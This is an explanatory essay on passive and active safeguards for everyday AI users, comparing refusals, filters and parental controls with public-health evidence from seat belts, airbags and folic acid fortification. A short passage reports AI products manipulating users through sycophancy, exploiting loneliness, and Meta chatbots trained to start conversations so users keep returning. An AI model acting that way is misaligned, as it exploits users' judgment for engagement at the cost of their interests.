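# Passive and Active Safeguards for Everyday AI Users

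## What are passive and active safeguards?

Passive and active safeguards are two ways of protecting people who use AI chatbots, companion apps and voice assistants. A passive safeguard works without the user having to do anything. For example, a filter that blocks instructions for self-harm works whether or not the user thinks about safety. An active safeguard works only if the user, or someone caring for them, does something, often repeatedly. A warning that a chatbot can make mistakes, for instance, helps only if the user checks the answer.

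People disagree about how far an ordinary user's safety should depend on what companies build in, and how far on the user's own care. The argument is currently fiercest over children. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls on the US Congress to place a legal duty of care on companies that develop and deploy chatbots, which would oblige them to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors. The advocacy group argues that companies can quietly drop voluntary commitments, that they profit from keeping users engaged, and that teenagers may drift to less guarded chatbots without their parents' knowledge. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that solutions to many of these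 problems "should start with parents", because families differ and a ban or a sweeping content rule treats them all alike. The same argument applies to adults, with the user's own care in place of the parents'.

### A distinction from public health

The two terms come from injury prevention. William Haddon, a physician who headed the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, began using them in the early 1960s. Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, define passive protection as measures that "do not require individual cooperation in order to be effective". In their example, purifying a city's water supply protects every household connected to it. Boiling also kills the germs, but requiring people to boil their own water protects households only when they remember to do it. Baker and Haddon prefer passive protection "whenever feasible", which leaves room for active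 measures where no automatic one is available.

Most safeguards fall somewhere between fully passive, like treating water at the waterworks, and fully active, like boiling it in a kettle. Haddon's 1980 article *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* treats active and passive as the two ends of a scale, from measures that require much individual action to those that require none. A safeguard can be placed roughly on this scale by how often somebody must act: never, once, or every time.

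Childhood poisoning shows how much a safeguard's position on that scale can matter. The National Academies' *Prevention of Injury* compares three ways of keeping children safe from toxic substances in the home. If the manufacturer puts less than a toxic dose in each container, neither parent nor child has to do anything. A childproof cap takes a small effort after each use, and people sometimes leave it off. Telling parents to lock the cabinet every time requires the most effort from them and achieves the least. The chapter links this to a general finding of health-behavior research that fewer people adopt a precaution when it must be taken more often or requires more effort. The United States adopted the two less demanding approaches in 1970. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Prevention Research* (1999), the Poison Prevention Packaging Act required childproof containers and limited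 baby aspirin to 30 pills a bottle. Poisoning deaths among children under five fell from 226 in 1970 to 55 in 1985, though poison control centers also contributed to the decline.

Ambrose favors a safeguard that requires a single action from a parent, a "child flag" in the operating system of a phone or computer. The parent would switch it on once per device, and it would then signal to apps and websites that the user is underage. Apps and sites with age-restricted content would have to check for the signal and, if it is present, block that content. The parent would not have to set up each app separately.

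A measure that looks passive can also depend on people for more upkeep than its designers hoped. According to *GIS and Injury Prevention and Control*, people once regarded smoke alarms as a cure-all for deaths in house fires, but the deaths continued, and safety campaigns now teach households to test the batteries regularly.

Haddon thought the scale was useful partly because it forces people to ask who should do what. His example was the car industry, which resisted rules on automatic crash protection, such as airbags, for more than a decade and argued that responsibility lay with individuals.

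### Who can supply a safeguard

With AI, at least three parties share the duties. The model developer is the company that trains the underlying AI model, the app builder is the company or person that turns a model into a product, and the end user is whoever talks to it. Apple's voice assistant, Siri, is an everyday example. *Siri's biggest upgrade in years comes with help from Gemini* (Bhatia, 2026) reported that Apple was using models powered by Gemini, Google's AI, for a new version of Siri. That version reached the public in September with iOS 27, according to *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (AppleInsider, 2026). On a simple reading, Google is the model developer, Apple is the app builder, and the iPhone's owner is the end user.

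The same company can be both developer and builder. In MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), Apple's software chief Craig Federighi stresses that Apple uses none of the Gemini models that Google deploys, which makes Apple partly a model developer too. OpenAI fills both roles for ChatGPT, while a two-person startup can sell a companion app built on a model that someone else trained. Where the difference between developer and builder does not matter, "vendor" covers both.

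Often it does matter, because the two control different things. Microsoft's *Mitigate potential harms*, a training unit for people who build AI applications, sorts the available protections into four layers:

- **The model.** The builder can choose one suited to the task, or train it further on the builder's own data.
- **The safety system around the model.** Microsoft's own content filters, for instance, sort prompts and responses by severity in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.
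- **The standing instructions.** The app sends these to the model along with the user's words, sometimes with trusted reference material attached.
- **The user experience.** This includes the interface, which can restrict what people may type, and the documentation, which should describe the system's limits.

A developer decides what the model learns in its original training, and a builder writes the instructions and designs the interface. Filters can come from either one, or from the cloud platform in between. For the user, everything on Microsoft's list is passive except the documentation, which helps only the people who read it.

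Companies with no part in the AI product can also supply passive safeguards. A bank can stop a payment to an account it suspects of fraud. A phone network can block calls that carry a forged number, and an app store can refuse to list an app that undresses people in photographs. The bank and the phone network have an advantage over AI vendors because their checks do not depend on which AI model the criminal used or whether its developer built in any protection.

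### Three kinds of harm

How much a user's own care can achieve depends on where the harm comes from.

Other people can **use AI against the user**, for example through a cloned voice that begs for bail money, a fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment, or a fluent phishing email. In these cases the target at least wants the protection to work, so they have good reason to be alert if alertness helps.

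**Misuse** is the use of AI to harm other people or oneself. It includes fraud, sexual fakes and requests for help with a dangerous act. The cloned-voice call is also misuse on the caller's part. An active safeguard makes little sense against a determined fraudster, because it depends on the user to take precautions against harm the user intends. A user who is thinking of suicide may want help but is poorly placed to search a settings menu for it.

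Sexual deepfakes show the problem most clearly. The woman whose face appears in one may never have opened the app that made it, in which case she had no warning to read or setting to change. Within the product, she can be protected only by a refusal or filter that works on someone else's account without any action from her.

**Manipulation by the AI product itself.** Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment instead of informing it. A chatbot may flatter users and agree with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests, which is called sycophancy, or it may play on loneliness to prolong a conversation. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites leaked documents on how Meta trained its chatbots to start conversations unprompted so that users would keep returning. The company that would have to supply the safeguard then benefits from the behavior it is meant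 to restrain. Ambrose doubts that the problem is so large, and warns lawmakers against making sycophancy a scapegoat and against the claim that chatbots are addictive.

### Ten common AI safeguards

The table lists ten protections that users of everyday AI products are likely to meet, roughly in order of how much the user has to do, starting with those that require nothing.

| Safeguard | Who supplies it | What the user must do | How often |
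|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals: the model declines a harmful request | Model developer, through training; app builder, through standing instructions | Nothing | Never |
| Output filters: separate software blocks a harmful answer | Model developer, cloud platform or app builder | Nothing | Never |
| Age prediction: the system estimates who is a minor and applies stricter rules | App builder | Nothing, unless it mistakes an adult for a minor; the adult must then prove their age | Never for most people, once for a misplaced adult |
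| Opt-outs, such as from the use of one's chats to train models | App builder | Learn that the setting exists, find it and switch it off | Once |
| Parental controls | App builder, sometimes the maker of the operating system | A parent sets them up; some also need the child's consent | Once, then whenever needs change |
| Confirmation prompts before the AI acts | App builder | Read the proposed action and judge it | Every action |
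| AI labels on chatbots or on generated content | App builder, or the platform that shows the content | Notice the label and adjust one's trust | Every encounter |
| Disclaimers that the AI can be wrong | App builder | Remember the warning and check the answer | Every answer that matters |
| Break reminders | App builder | Stop | Every reminder |
| Training courses on AI or scams | Vendors, schools, charities | Attend, remember the lesson and apply it under pressure | Once to attend, then at every risk |

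A single product can combine several of these. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes automatic placement by estimated age, break reminders, cues that identify ChatGPT as AI, and a partnership with the organization CodeAI to teach students how AI works. BetaNews' *OpenAI introduces parental controls for ChatGPT* mentions training for older people on how to spot scams, which OpenAI arranged with the American association AARP.

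Whether a safeguard is passive or active depends largely on the default setting. If the default is protective, users are covered without changing anything. Otherwise, they have to change the setting themselves. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists examples of both. The setting that reduces sensitive content is on by default. The setting that lets OpenAI use a teenager's conversations to improve its models is also on by default, and a parent who objects has to turn it off.

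Parental controls are the easiest entry in the table to misclassify, because OpenAI's announcement of the teen version lists additional controls for parents among its "stronger built-in safety protections for teens". Some of the protection is built in, since OpenAI moves anyone it believes to be under 18 into the teen version without asking. But the parent and teenager have to set up the parental controls themselves. One must send an invitation by email or phone number, and the other must accept it, before the parent can switch off image generation or set quiet hours, which block access at chosen times and are off by default. Either of them can undo the link at any time, although OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does so.

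OpenAI may also send a parent a safety notification if trained reviewers identify a serious self-harm concern in a teenager's chats, but only while the two accounts are linked. A parent who has never heard of the feature won't receive one. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* notes that many of the teen version's most important learning features require a parent to link accounts and choose settings, and that a newcomer may struggle to find them. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain* also treats the controls as separate from the default protections.

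A safeguard described as automatic can still be an active one. When parental controls first came out, the technology site Thurrott quoted OpenAI as saying that families could "link accounts to automatically get stronger" safeguards. Those safeguards apply automatically only after two people have acted to link their accounts, so the arrangement as a whole is active, however little they have to do afterwards.

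### Efficacy, uptake and population effect

Comparing safeguards of such different kinds takes a common measure. Efficacy is the share of harm that a safeguard prevents among the people it actually covers. Uptake is the share of people at risk whom it actually covers. The population effect is the share of all harm that it prevents, and it follows roughly from the other two:

**population effect ≈ efficacy × uptake**

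If everyone faces the same risk, the share of total harm a safeguard prevents is its uptake (the share of people it covers) multiplied by its efficacy (the fraction of harm it prevents among them). Boiling water has very high efficacy but low uptake, and the reverse is true of a crude content filter that runs on every account. A passive safeguard that hardly works will do little good, however many people it reaches.

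The formula is only approximate because some people run more risk than others. A more exact version also multiplies by the average risk of the people covered divided by the average risk of everyone, where both averages are the risks people would face without the safeguard. This ratio tends to be below one for active safeguards. The National Academies chapter found that the groups in most danger are usually the hardest to persuade or compel, such as teenagers and drunk drivers, who wear seat belts less than other people do. Parental controls may well follow the same pattern if the parents who link accounts are mostly those who were already paying attention.

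Passive safeguards also have an uptake problem. A filter covers everyone who uses the product that contains it, until they switch to a rival without one. Americans for Responsible Innovation worries about teenagers making this switch. For the woman in the fake sexual image, protection depends on whether the person who wants to make it can find a tool that will do it, regardless of which apps she uses herself.

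## What does car safety show about automatic protection?

In the early 1970s most American cars had seat belts, and most drivers left them unfastened. Over the next twenty years the government and the car industry tried to reduce crash deaths with advertising, buzzers, locks on the ignition, automatic belts, airbags and laws. Researchers measured the results, so the active and passive safeguards can be compared numerically.

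### Advertising, buzzers and starter locks

One television campaign for seat belts ran in a community whose cable system had two separate feeds. Viewers on one feed repeatedly saw a variety of professionally made messages urging them to buckle up. Baker and Haddon report that the messages did not increase belt use. Showing them nationally would have cost about $7 million. A single campaign can't prove that no advertisement would work, but the second feed makes it hard to attribute the result to some other change in the town.

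Carmakers then fitted cars of the 1972 model year with a buzzer and a light that came on when people in the front seats had not buckled up. These had no substantial effect either, because most people found ways around them.

Starter locks, which came with the 1974 models, went further by preventing the car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. In early results, about half the drivers of these cars wore belts, compared with a quarter in cars without the locks. That was a large gain, though Baker and Haddon stressed that almost half the drivers still managed to drive unbelted.

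The lock requirement lasted about fourteen months, too short a time to show what the locks could do across all the cars on the road. Many motorists resented the locks for keeping their cars from starting, and in October 1974 Congress took away the regulator's power to require them. A light and a sound lasting four to eight seconds replaced the locks, according to *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a review for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Belt use among drivers in a survey of US cities then fell from 19% in 1976 to 11% in 1979.

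### Belts and airbags compared

Airbags avoided this problem because they required no action from the driver. The regulator had been considering them since 1969, and in 1977 it predicted that they would cut deaths by 40% and save 9,000 lives a year. Its analysts based this on laboratory crashes. Airbags had protected dummies in head-on impacts at 35 miles per hour, so the analysts assumed that they would prevent nearly all deaths in real frontal crashes up to that severity. In 1984 two NHTSA analysts separately reviewed about 800 deaths of unbelted people. Both concluded that an airbag would probably not have helped in roughly three quarters of them, because the victims had, for example, hit the side of the car or been thrown out of it. The agency halved its estimate to 20%. Once enough cars had airbags to measure the effect on the road, the reduction was 11% to 12%.

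Seat belts protect the people who wear them much more than airbags do. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 1998* estimates that belts reduce fatal injuries by 45% for people in the front seats of cars, compared with 11% for airbags. The belt figure comes from comparing the driver and front passenger of the same car in a crash, so careful driving by belt wearers can't explain the difference. When neither wore a belt, 98 drivers died for every 100 passengers. When only the driver wore one, 49 drivers died for every 100 passengers. Kahane combines this comparison with the matching ones for passengers and gets a reduction of 48%, close to the official 45%.

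The population effect of seat belts is their efficacy multiplied by the share of people who wear them. In 1983 only 14% of drivers buckled up, so belts would have prevented about 6% of front-seat deaths (0.45 × 0.14). By late 1991 use had reached 59%, according to NHTSA's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Occupant Protection* (1992), which raises the figure to about 27%. Airbags would prevent about 11% whatever the occupants did, so belts prevent more deaths once use passes about 24% (11 ÷ 45).

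| Belt use | Share of front-seat deaths that belts would prevent |
|---|---|
| 14% (1983) | 6% |
| 24% | 11%, the same as airbags |
| 59% (1991) | 27% |
| 86% (2012) | 39% |
| 91% (2024) | 41% |

The last row is close to the current rate of seat belt use. Safe Home Alabama's *Seat Belt Use in 2024* gives a national estimate of 91.2% for adults in front seats, which is not statistically different from 91.9% the year before. NHTSA's 2025 survey also found no significant change in front-seat use.

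NHTSA's *Effectiveness of Occupant Protection Systems and Their Use* (1999) estimates that an airbag cuts the risk of death by 14% for an unbelted driver and by 9% for a belted one. Together, the belt and airbag prevent about 50% of deaths among drivers who buckle up, only five percentage points more than the belt alone.

### Why the sum is too generous

The percentages in the table are too high because the people most at risk are less likely to wear belts. Belt wearers drive more carefully and have milder crashes than other people, according to research collected in Science Serving Society's *Effectiveness of Occupant Protection Devices When Used* (1991).

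In 1998, observers on the road saw 69% of people wearing belts, while the reported rate among car occupants in fatal crashes was 58%. Part of that difference arises because a crash isn't recorded as fatal if a belt saves the only person in danger. But NHTSA's estimates for the same year also suggest that non-wearers ran a higher than average risk. NHTSA estimated that belts saved 11,088 lives and would have saved 20,355 if everyone over the age of four had worn them. Belts therefore delivered 54% of their possible benefit, compared with the roughly 69% expected if non-wearers had run only an average risk.

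Recent figures suggest the gap is still wide. The National Safety Council reports that unrestrained people made up 48.4% of deaths in 2024, when fewer than one in ten front-seat occupants went without a belt. If the unbelted were a random sample of travelers, they would account for about 15%. The 48.4% share and the 45% efficacy figure together imply that roughly 66% of the people who would have died without belts were wearing them. The population effect is then about 30% instead of 41%. This calculation is rough because the survey covers only front seats in daylight and belts work better in light trucks than in cars.

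The break-even rate of belt use changes for the same reason. Belts save more lives than airbags when 24% of the people heading for a potentially fatal crash are wearing them, which requires a higher rate of belt use among drivers in general.

A direct measurement in NHTSA's 1992 evaluation also fell below the formula's prediction. Drivers in airbag-equipped cars, 57% of whom wore their belts in 1991, had a 23% lower risk of death than drivers in belt-only cars at 1983 rates of belt use. Multiplying efficacy by uptake predicts a reduction of about 30%. The measured estimate had bounds of 13% and 33%, so the two figures are compatible, but the shortfall is in the expected direction.

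### Belts that fastened themselves

Automatic belts were an attempt to protect people as well as a seat belt does while reaching as many people as an airbag does. In 1984 NHTSA ordered carmakers to phase in automatic protection for the front seats of cars and let them choose how to provide it. In the first year of the phase-in, 91% of the cars that complied had automatic belts and 9% had airbags.

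Motorized belts were the most effective kind of automatic seat belt at getting people covered. When the driver turned on the ignition, a motor moved the upper end of a shoulder strap along a track above the door until the strap lay across the driver's chest. In a 1991 survey of 19 cities, 97% of drivers wore the strap in cars where they could not disconnect it and 91% in cars where they could, compared with 56% in cars of similar age with ordinary belts.

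But the motor moved only the shoulder strap, and the driver still had to fasten a separate lap belt by hand. In a North Carolina survey, only 29% did. People may well have felt the car had already buckled them in. Other surveys found 43% and 69%, so the national rate is uncertain, but all three figures are well below the rate for the shoulder strap. Without the lap belt, a person can slide under the strap and has less protection against being thrown from the car. Kahane estimates that these shoulder belts were 32% effective, averaged across people who did and didn't fasten the lap belt, compared with 45% for an ordinary lap-and-shoulder belt.

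At 1991 rates of use, motorized belts still prevented more deaths than ordinary belts. Multiplying their 97% use by their 32% effectiveness gives an estimated 31% of deaths prevented, against 25% for ordinary belts at 56% use. By 1994 the order had reversed. In late-model cars with ordinary belts, 69% of people wore them, while use of motorized belts had fallen to 78%. At those rates, ordinary belts prevented an estimated 31% of deaths and motorized belts 25%.

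Some carmakers used a cheaper design that failed more quickly. They attached a complete lap-and-shoulder belt to the door, so that it moved into place when the door closed. The belt also had a buckle, and when the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked 253 parked cars with these belts in 1987, it found that owners had unbuckled more than 99% of them. Once unbuckled, the belt had to be fastened by hand on every trip, like an ordinary one. Carmakers had dropped all automatic belts by 1997.

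### When airbags killed children

An airbag has about a twentieth of a second to inflate, so it must open with great force. Airbags in cars from the late 1980s and early 1990s commonly opened at 200 miles per hour or more, partly because of low belt use. Fewer than one driver in five wore a belt when regulators set the standard, so they tested whether the bag could stop an unbelted adult dummy in a crash at 30 miles per hour. A bag powerful enough to do that can kill someone who is very close to it when it opens.

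Babies in rear-facing seats were always close to the airbag. Older children slid forward when the driver braked, especially if they wore no belt, and short drivers often sat near the steering wheel. By January 2009, NHTSA had confirmed that airbags had killed 191 children and 92 adult drivers in relatively low-speed crashes. Early passenger airbags raised the risk of death for children up to 12 in the front seat by 22%. For a baby in a rear-facing seat, they made death in a head-on impact about five and a half times as likely.

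The government first responded with advice. It warned parents in December 1991 not to put rear-facing seats in front of an airbag, and in 1995 it told them that the back seat was the safest place for children of any age. New warning labels followed, and manufacturers wrote to owners. The advice addressed a real problem with how children were seated. By September 1998 airbags had killed 51 children who were not in rear-facing seats, and NHTSA reported in 1999 that 46 of them had been unbelted, badly belted or out of position.

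A rule of March 1997 then let manufacturers use a gentler test, and most reduced the force of their airbags within two model years. Between 1998 and 2003, the older bags killed 353 children per billion vehicle-years (a vehicle-year is one vehicle on the road for one year), and the redesigned bags killed 62, a fall of 83%. Parents with old and new cars heard the same advice in those years, so the advice is unlikely to explain the difference. Adults lost no measurable protection from the redesign. From 2003, manufacturers phased in bags that stay off, or open gently, when a sensor detects a small passenger. As of January 2009, NHTSA had no confirmed case of one of these bags killing a child in a low-speed crash.

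Advice also helped, and Kahane gives part of the credit to an "unprecedented educational effort" to move children to the back. It is harder to say how many lives advice saved by itself. The best evidence on what people did when they could choose comes from pickup trucks. Many had no back seat suitable for a child, so they came with a switch to turn off the passenger airbag. A survey in 2000 found that 98% of the drivers knew about the switch. They had turned the airbag off for 86% of babies but only 30% of children aged 11 and 12, although the official advice covered both. They had also turned it off for about 15% of adults between 20 and 59, who needed it on.

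Kahane estimates that the switches saved 22 children by the end of 2012, and that 114 adults died because somebody had left the bag off. This comparison somewhat understates the switches' benefit, because without them regulators might not have allowed passenger airbags in those trucks at all, and the bags saved 453 adults. Still, a sensor turns the bag on or off for each passenger without anyone having to remember, and manufacturers gradually removed the switches once they had sensors.

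### How belts came to save the most lives

Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts account for 329,715 of them, or 54%, and frontal airbags for 42,856. Other built-in features, such as steering columns that absorb the driver's impact and doors that stay shut in a crash, account for 231,039. Passive measures together therefore saved nearly as many people as belts did, although no single passive measure saved close to that number.

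The exact split depends on the order of the calculation. Kahane starts with a modern car and removes its safety features on paper, newest first, counting the extra deaths at each step. A different order would give the same total but could divide it differently among the features. Kahane credits belts with saving 15,485 lives in 2012, while the agency's official count of lives saved directly by belts is 12,174.

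Seat belts protect people better than airbags do, partly because they help in more kinds of crash. Airbags do almost nothing in a rollover, but seat belts in cars cut rollover deaths by 74%, mostly by keeping people inside. Being thrown from the car makes death nearly four times as likely.

Seat belts were also already in nearly every car by the early 1980s, so persuading more people to wear them could save lives immediately. A new passive device becomes common only as people replace their cars. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, was in every new car in 2012 but in only about a fifth of the cars on the road.

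Seat belt use rose mainly because of laws requiring it. New York's law took effect in December 1984, and 29 states had such laws in force by 1987. Belt use among drivers in the 19-city survey rose from 14% in 1984 to 42% in 1987. Vehicle technology saved 4,835 lives in 1984 and about 11,300 in 1988, the only abrupt change in half a century of otherwise gradual improvement.

Pressure for a passive safeguard helped an active one succeed, because the rule on automatic protection helped bring about these belt laws. NHTSA had given the states a choice between automatic protection and belt laws, and carmakers joined the campaign for the laws. According to the agency, this "broke the logjam" in state legislatures.

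Enforcement made a further difference. Some states let police stop a car because someone inside wasn't wearing a belt, while others let them issue a ticket for it only after stopping the car for another offense. In 1998, average belt use was 79% in the first group, 62% in the second, and 56% in New Hampshire, which had no belt law for adults. States that chose strict enforcement may have had more safety-minded drivers to begin with, so the law may not explain the whole gap. National campaigns, including "Click It or Ticket" from 2003, combined publicity with visible policing, so drivers who ignored them risked a ticket, unlike those who ignored the cable advertisements.

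Reminders by themselves contributed little in the early years. The short warning that replaced the starter lock was standard in new cars throughout the late 1970s, while belt use declined. Better belt design probably did more. Early shoulder belts were separate from the lap belt, and only 15% to 25% of the people who fastened the lap belt also fastened the shoulder belt. Joining the two let people fasten both with one click. A reel that let the strap out when the wearer leaned forward, and locked it in a crash, made the belt comfortable enough for daily use. Drivers fastened the combined belt at least as often as they had fastened the lap belt alone.

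Automatic protection is therefore not always better. How much a safeguard achieves depends largely on how many people use it, which in 1983 favored the airbag. But an active device can protect people better if it is much more effective when used, and if law and design both support its use. The seat belt had unusual advantages here, because fastening it takes one movement, the same on every trip, and a police officer can see from outside the car whether someone is wearing it.

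### Do safer cars make drivers careless?

In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers respond to protection by taking more risks, which is known as risk compensation. A driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to slow down. This objection applies to active and passive devices alike. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without the legally required safety devices. Peltzman's analysis of death statistics suggested that riskier driving had canceled out virtually all of this gain. In the data over time, fewer car occupants died but more pedestrians did.

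If Peltzman was right, the efficacy figures above are misleading, because they measure what a belt or an airbag does once a crash has happened and don't count any increase in the number of crashes. Comparing two people in the same car can't show whether he was right, because both are exposed to the same driving. The finding that belt wearers drive more carefully than other people can't show it either. Cautious people may be more willing to buckle up, so the finding doesn't tell us how reckless drivers respond when a law makes them do so.

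A better test is whether deaths fall as much as expected when a whole population starts wearing belts. NHTSA once thought belts might prevent close to 60% of deaths. Countries with belt laws were saving fewer lives than that implied, which could have been a sign of risk compensation. But when the agency reanalyzed its crash data with better adjustments for severity, the estimate fell to 49%. It then compared the rise in belt use with the fall in deaths in 11 countries and Canadian provinces that had passed belt laws, which implied an efficacy of 47%. If drivers had offset much of the benefit by driving less safely, this figure should have been well below 49%. However, the 49% estimate was imprecise, with bounds of 37% and 68%, so a modest amount of compensation could have gone unnoticed.

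In a 2003 study of seat belt laws in American states, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that higher seat belt use reduced total traffic deaths, though by less than NHTSA's figures implied. They found no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly.

The long-run record also makes it hard to believe that drivers cancelled the whole benefit of safer vehicles by taking more risks. Between 1960 and 2012 the death rate per mile for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81%. Kahane attributes a 56% reduction in risk to vehicle technology and a further 57% reduction to everything else, including driver behavior, better roads, better medicine and an older population of drivers. Those other trends could mask some extra risk-taking, and the figures leave out pedestrians. But if extra risk-taking had cancelled the whole benefit for the people inside the vehicles, the other changes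 would have had to produce the entire 81% fall.

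## Do mandates protect people better than advice?

Seat belts and airbags are different devices, so comparing them mixes the effects of policy and hardware. Folic acid, the synthetic form of vitamin B9, allows a cleaner comparison. Governments have tried to get the same vitamin to women in early pregnancy by advising them to take it, by allowing producers to add it to food, and by requiring producers to add it.

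Folic acid prevents many neural tube defects, which occur when the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord fails to close. The most common is spina bifida. Anencephaly, in which much of the brain and skull is missing, is always fatal. In a 1991 trial, the UK's Medical Research Council randomly assigned 1,817 women who had already had an affected pregnancy to take folic acid or not, and the vitamin cut recurrences by 72%. The trial used 4 milligrams a day, ten times the usual dose. A study of mothers in Boston, Philadelphia and Toronto estimated that the usual 0.4 milligrams reduces the risk by about 60%.

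### Advising women

The neural tube closes within about 28 days of conception, often before a woman knows she is pregnant, so the official advice is to start taking folic acid when trying for a baby. Schoenaker, Stephenson and colleagues (2026) report in *Falling Use of Preconception Folic Acid Supplements and Neural Tube Defect Prevention* that the share of women in England who did so fell from 26% in 2020/21 to below 20% in 2024/25. Meanwhile, the share who started once they knew they were pregnant rose from 65% to 69%. Most women are evidently willing to take the tablets, but they start too late to prevent these defects.

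At 60% efficacy and 20% uptake, supplements would prevent about 12% of defects. The real figure is probably lower, since women who plan a pregnancy carefully may already run less risk. Roughly half of pregnancies are unplanned, and advice to prepare for conception can hardly reach the women who have them in time.

The English figures come from routine maternity statistics, which don't show why use declined. Use rose in London. The figures also lack a comparison group of women who received no advice, so use might have been even lower without the advice.

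Sometimes the advice itself goes wrong. *A forgotten supplement* (Marshall, 2026) describes the case of Evie Toombes, who was born with a neural tube defect in 2001. Her mother had seen a doctor for advice before conceiving. In 2021 a High Court judge ruled in Toombes's favor, accepting her account of what her mother understood about folic acid when she left the appointment.

### Leaving it to producers

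In 1996 US regulators ordered producers to add folic acid to enriched cereal grains by 1998. The order didn't cover corn masa flour, which is used in tortillas and tamales, and Hispanic women benefited less than others. In April 2016 the Food and Drug Administration allowed producers to fortify masa too, but didn't require it. Fortified masa is a passive safeguard for people who eat it, but like a voluntary commitment by an AI vendor, it exists only if companies choose to supply it.

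Few manufacturers chose to add folic acid. Twenty months after the FDA's decision, researchers who checked grocery stores in Atlanta found it in 10% of masa flour products and in no soft corn tortillas. Another survey found it in 7% of products. Khalid, Thomson and colleagues (2023), who cite both surveys in *The impact of voluntary folate fortification of corn masa flour*, looked for an effect in insurance claims for 2.6 million pregnancies between 2016 and 2020. They used the first year to forecast how many defects would have occurred without the decision, then compared the forecast with the actual number. In areas where at least 75% of residents were Hispanic, the rate was 188 per 100,000 pregnancies against a forecast of 202, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

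The study doesn't rule out that fortified masa works. Its margin of error runs from a 24% fall to an 11% rise, and its forecast rests on only four quarters of data. The insurance claims leave out uninsured women, who may be at the highest risk. Earlier research had found more defects among Hispanic women, but the claims show no significant difference between Hispanic and other areas even before the change. A woman's postal code was therefore probably a poor guide to what she ate.

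The shop surveys are more informative. With only a tenth of products fortified, even a very effective additive would have produced a fall too small for this method to detect. Blood tests support this interpretation, since folate levels among Hispanic women of childbearing age were no higher in 2017–2018 than in 2011–2016.

### Requiring it

In November 1998, Canada made it compulsory to fortify white flour, enriched pasta and cornmeal with folic acid. The most striking result came from Newfoundland, which had long had one of the highest rates of neural tube defects in North America. *A comprehensive evaluation of food fortification with folic acid* (Liu, West and colleagues, 2004) reports that the rate there fell by 78%, from 4.36 per 1,000 births in 1991–1997 to 0.96 in 1998–2001. The count included affected live births, stillbirths and terminated pregnancies.

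The flour probably doesn't account for the whole 78% fall. The before-and-after comparison had no control group, and the "before" years included an unexplained peak in 1995 and 1996. Against the average for 1976–1997, the fall is 72%. A bigger problem is that the rate had already dropped from 5.49 to 2.20 in 1997. Producers had been allowed to add folic acid since December 1996, but many switched only towards the end of 1997, when most babies born that year were already past the critical first month of pregnancy. Measured from the 1997 rate, the fall is 56%.

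Supplements may also have helped, because the share of women taking them rose from 17% to 28%. If supplements are 60% effective, though, that increase would have reduced defects by only about 7%. Liu and colleagues found that red blood cell folate in women who took no supplements was 31% higher two years after the mandate, so the vitamin was reaching women who had not sought it out.

Falls elsewhere were smaller:

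| Place | Fall in neural tube defects after fortification |
|---|---|
| Newfoundland | 78% |
| Nova Scotia | 54% |
| Ontario | 48% |
| Quebec | 32% |
| United States, affected pregnancies, 1995–1996 to 1999–2000 | 27% |
| United States, births only | 19% |

The best-known American figure, which Khalid and colleagues attribute to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), is a 36% fall between 1996 and 2006. It covers a longer period, so more could have changed besides flour. Results probably vary between places partly because the defects were more common in some of them beforehand. A supplement campaign in China cut the risk by 79% in the north, where the rate was about as high as Newfoundland's, and by 41% in the south, where it was much lower.

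### Britain's mandate

As of the first week of December 2026, the United Kingdom is about to require folic acid in non-wholemeal wheat flour, twenty years after its scientific advisers first recommended it. The law takes effect on December 13, according to a Cornwall Live headline reproduced in Good News For The UK's *New UK legislation mandates folic acid in non-wholemeal wheat flour from 2026* (2026). Some fortified flour may have reached shops already, since the government expected producers to begin in autumn 2025.

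The Food Standards Agency's *Folic acid* (2026) estimates that fortifying flour will reduce defects by around 20%. Supplements could prevent about 12% at current uptake. The flour delivers a much smaller dose, but it is expected to prevent more defects because 99% of households buy bread.

Doctors will still advise women to take folic acid supplements after flour is fortified. Each 100 grams of flour will contain 0.25 milligrams of folic acid, so a woman would have to eat 160 grams of flour a day, or about six or seven slices of white bread, to match the recommended tablet. The mandate also excludes wholemeal, non-wheat and imported flours, some of which are staples in minority communities. In November 2024 the UK's chief medical officers acknowledged that fortification might lead some women to stop taking supplements, and asked health professionals to keep recommending them. Supplement use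 in Newfoundland rose after fortification, which is mildly reassuring.

### Are the objections to fortification sound?

In *Reassessing Mandatory Folic Acid Fortification for Neural Tube Defect Prevention*, Westmark (2026) challenges both the evidence for these mandates and their ethics. She argues that before-and-after studies confuse the effect of fortified flour with that of rising prosperity. She mainly criticizes a meta-analysis of 14 such studies, covering 33 million people, which found a 44% lower risk of these defects after fortification. Defects were already declining in several of the countries, and all of them grew richer between the two periods.

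Westmark prefers an earlier comparison between countries that she published with a colleague. In 2013, the 70 countries that fortified a cereal grain averaged 13.30 defects per 10,000 births, and the 116 that did not averaged 13.32. Rates were lower in countries that spent more of their national income on health care, education and social protection.

Her criticism of uncontrolled studies is fair, and it applies to Newfoundland. But the comparison between countries has worse problems. It covers only a single year and does not account for when each mandate began, how many women took supplements, or how much folic acid producers in other countries added voluntarily. Countries with high defect rates also have more reason to adopt a mandate. If fortification then brought those rates down to the average, a single-year comparison would show no difference, even though the policy had worked.

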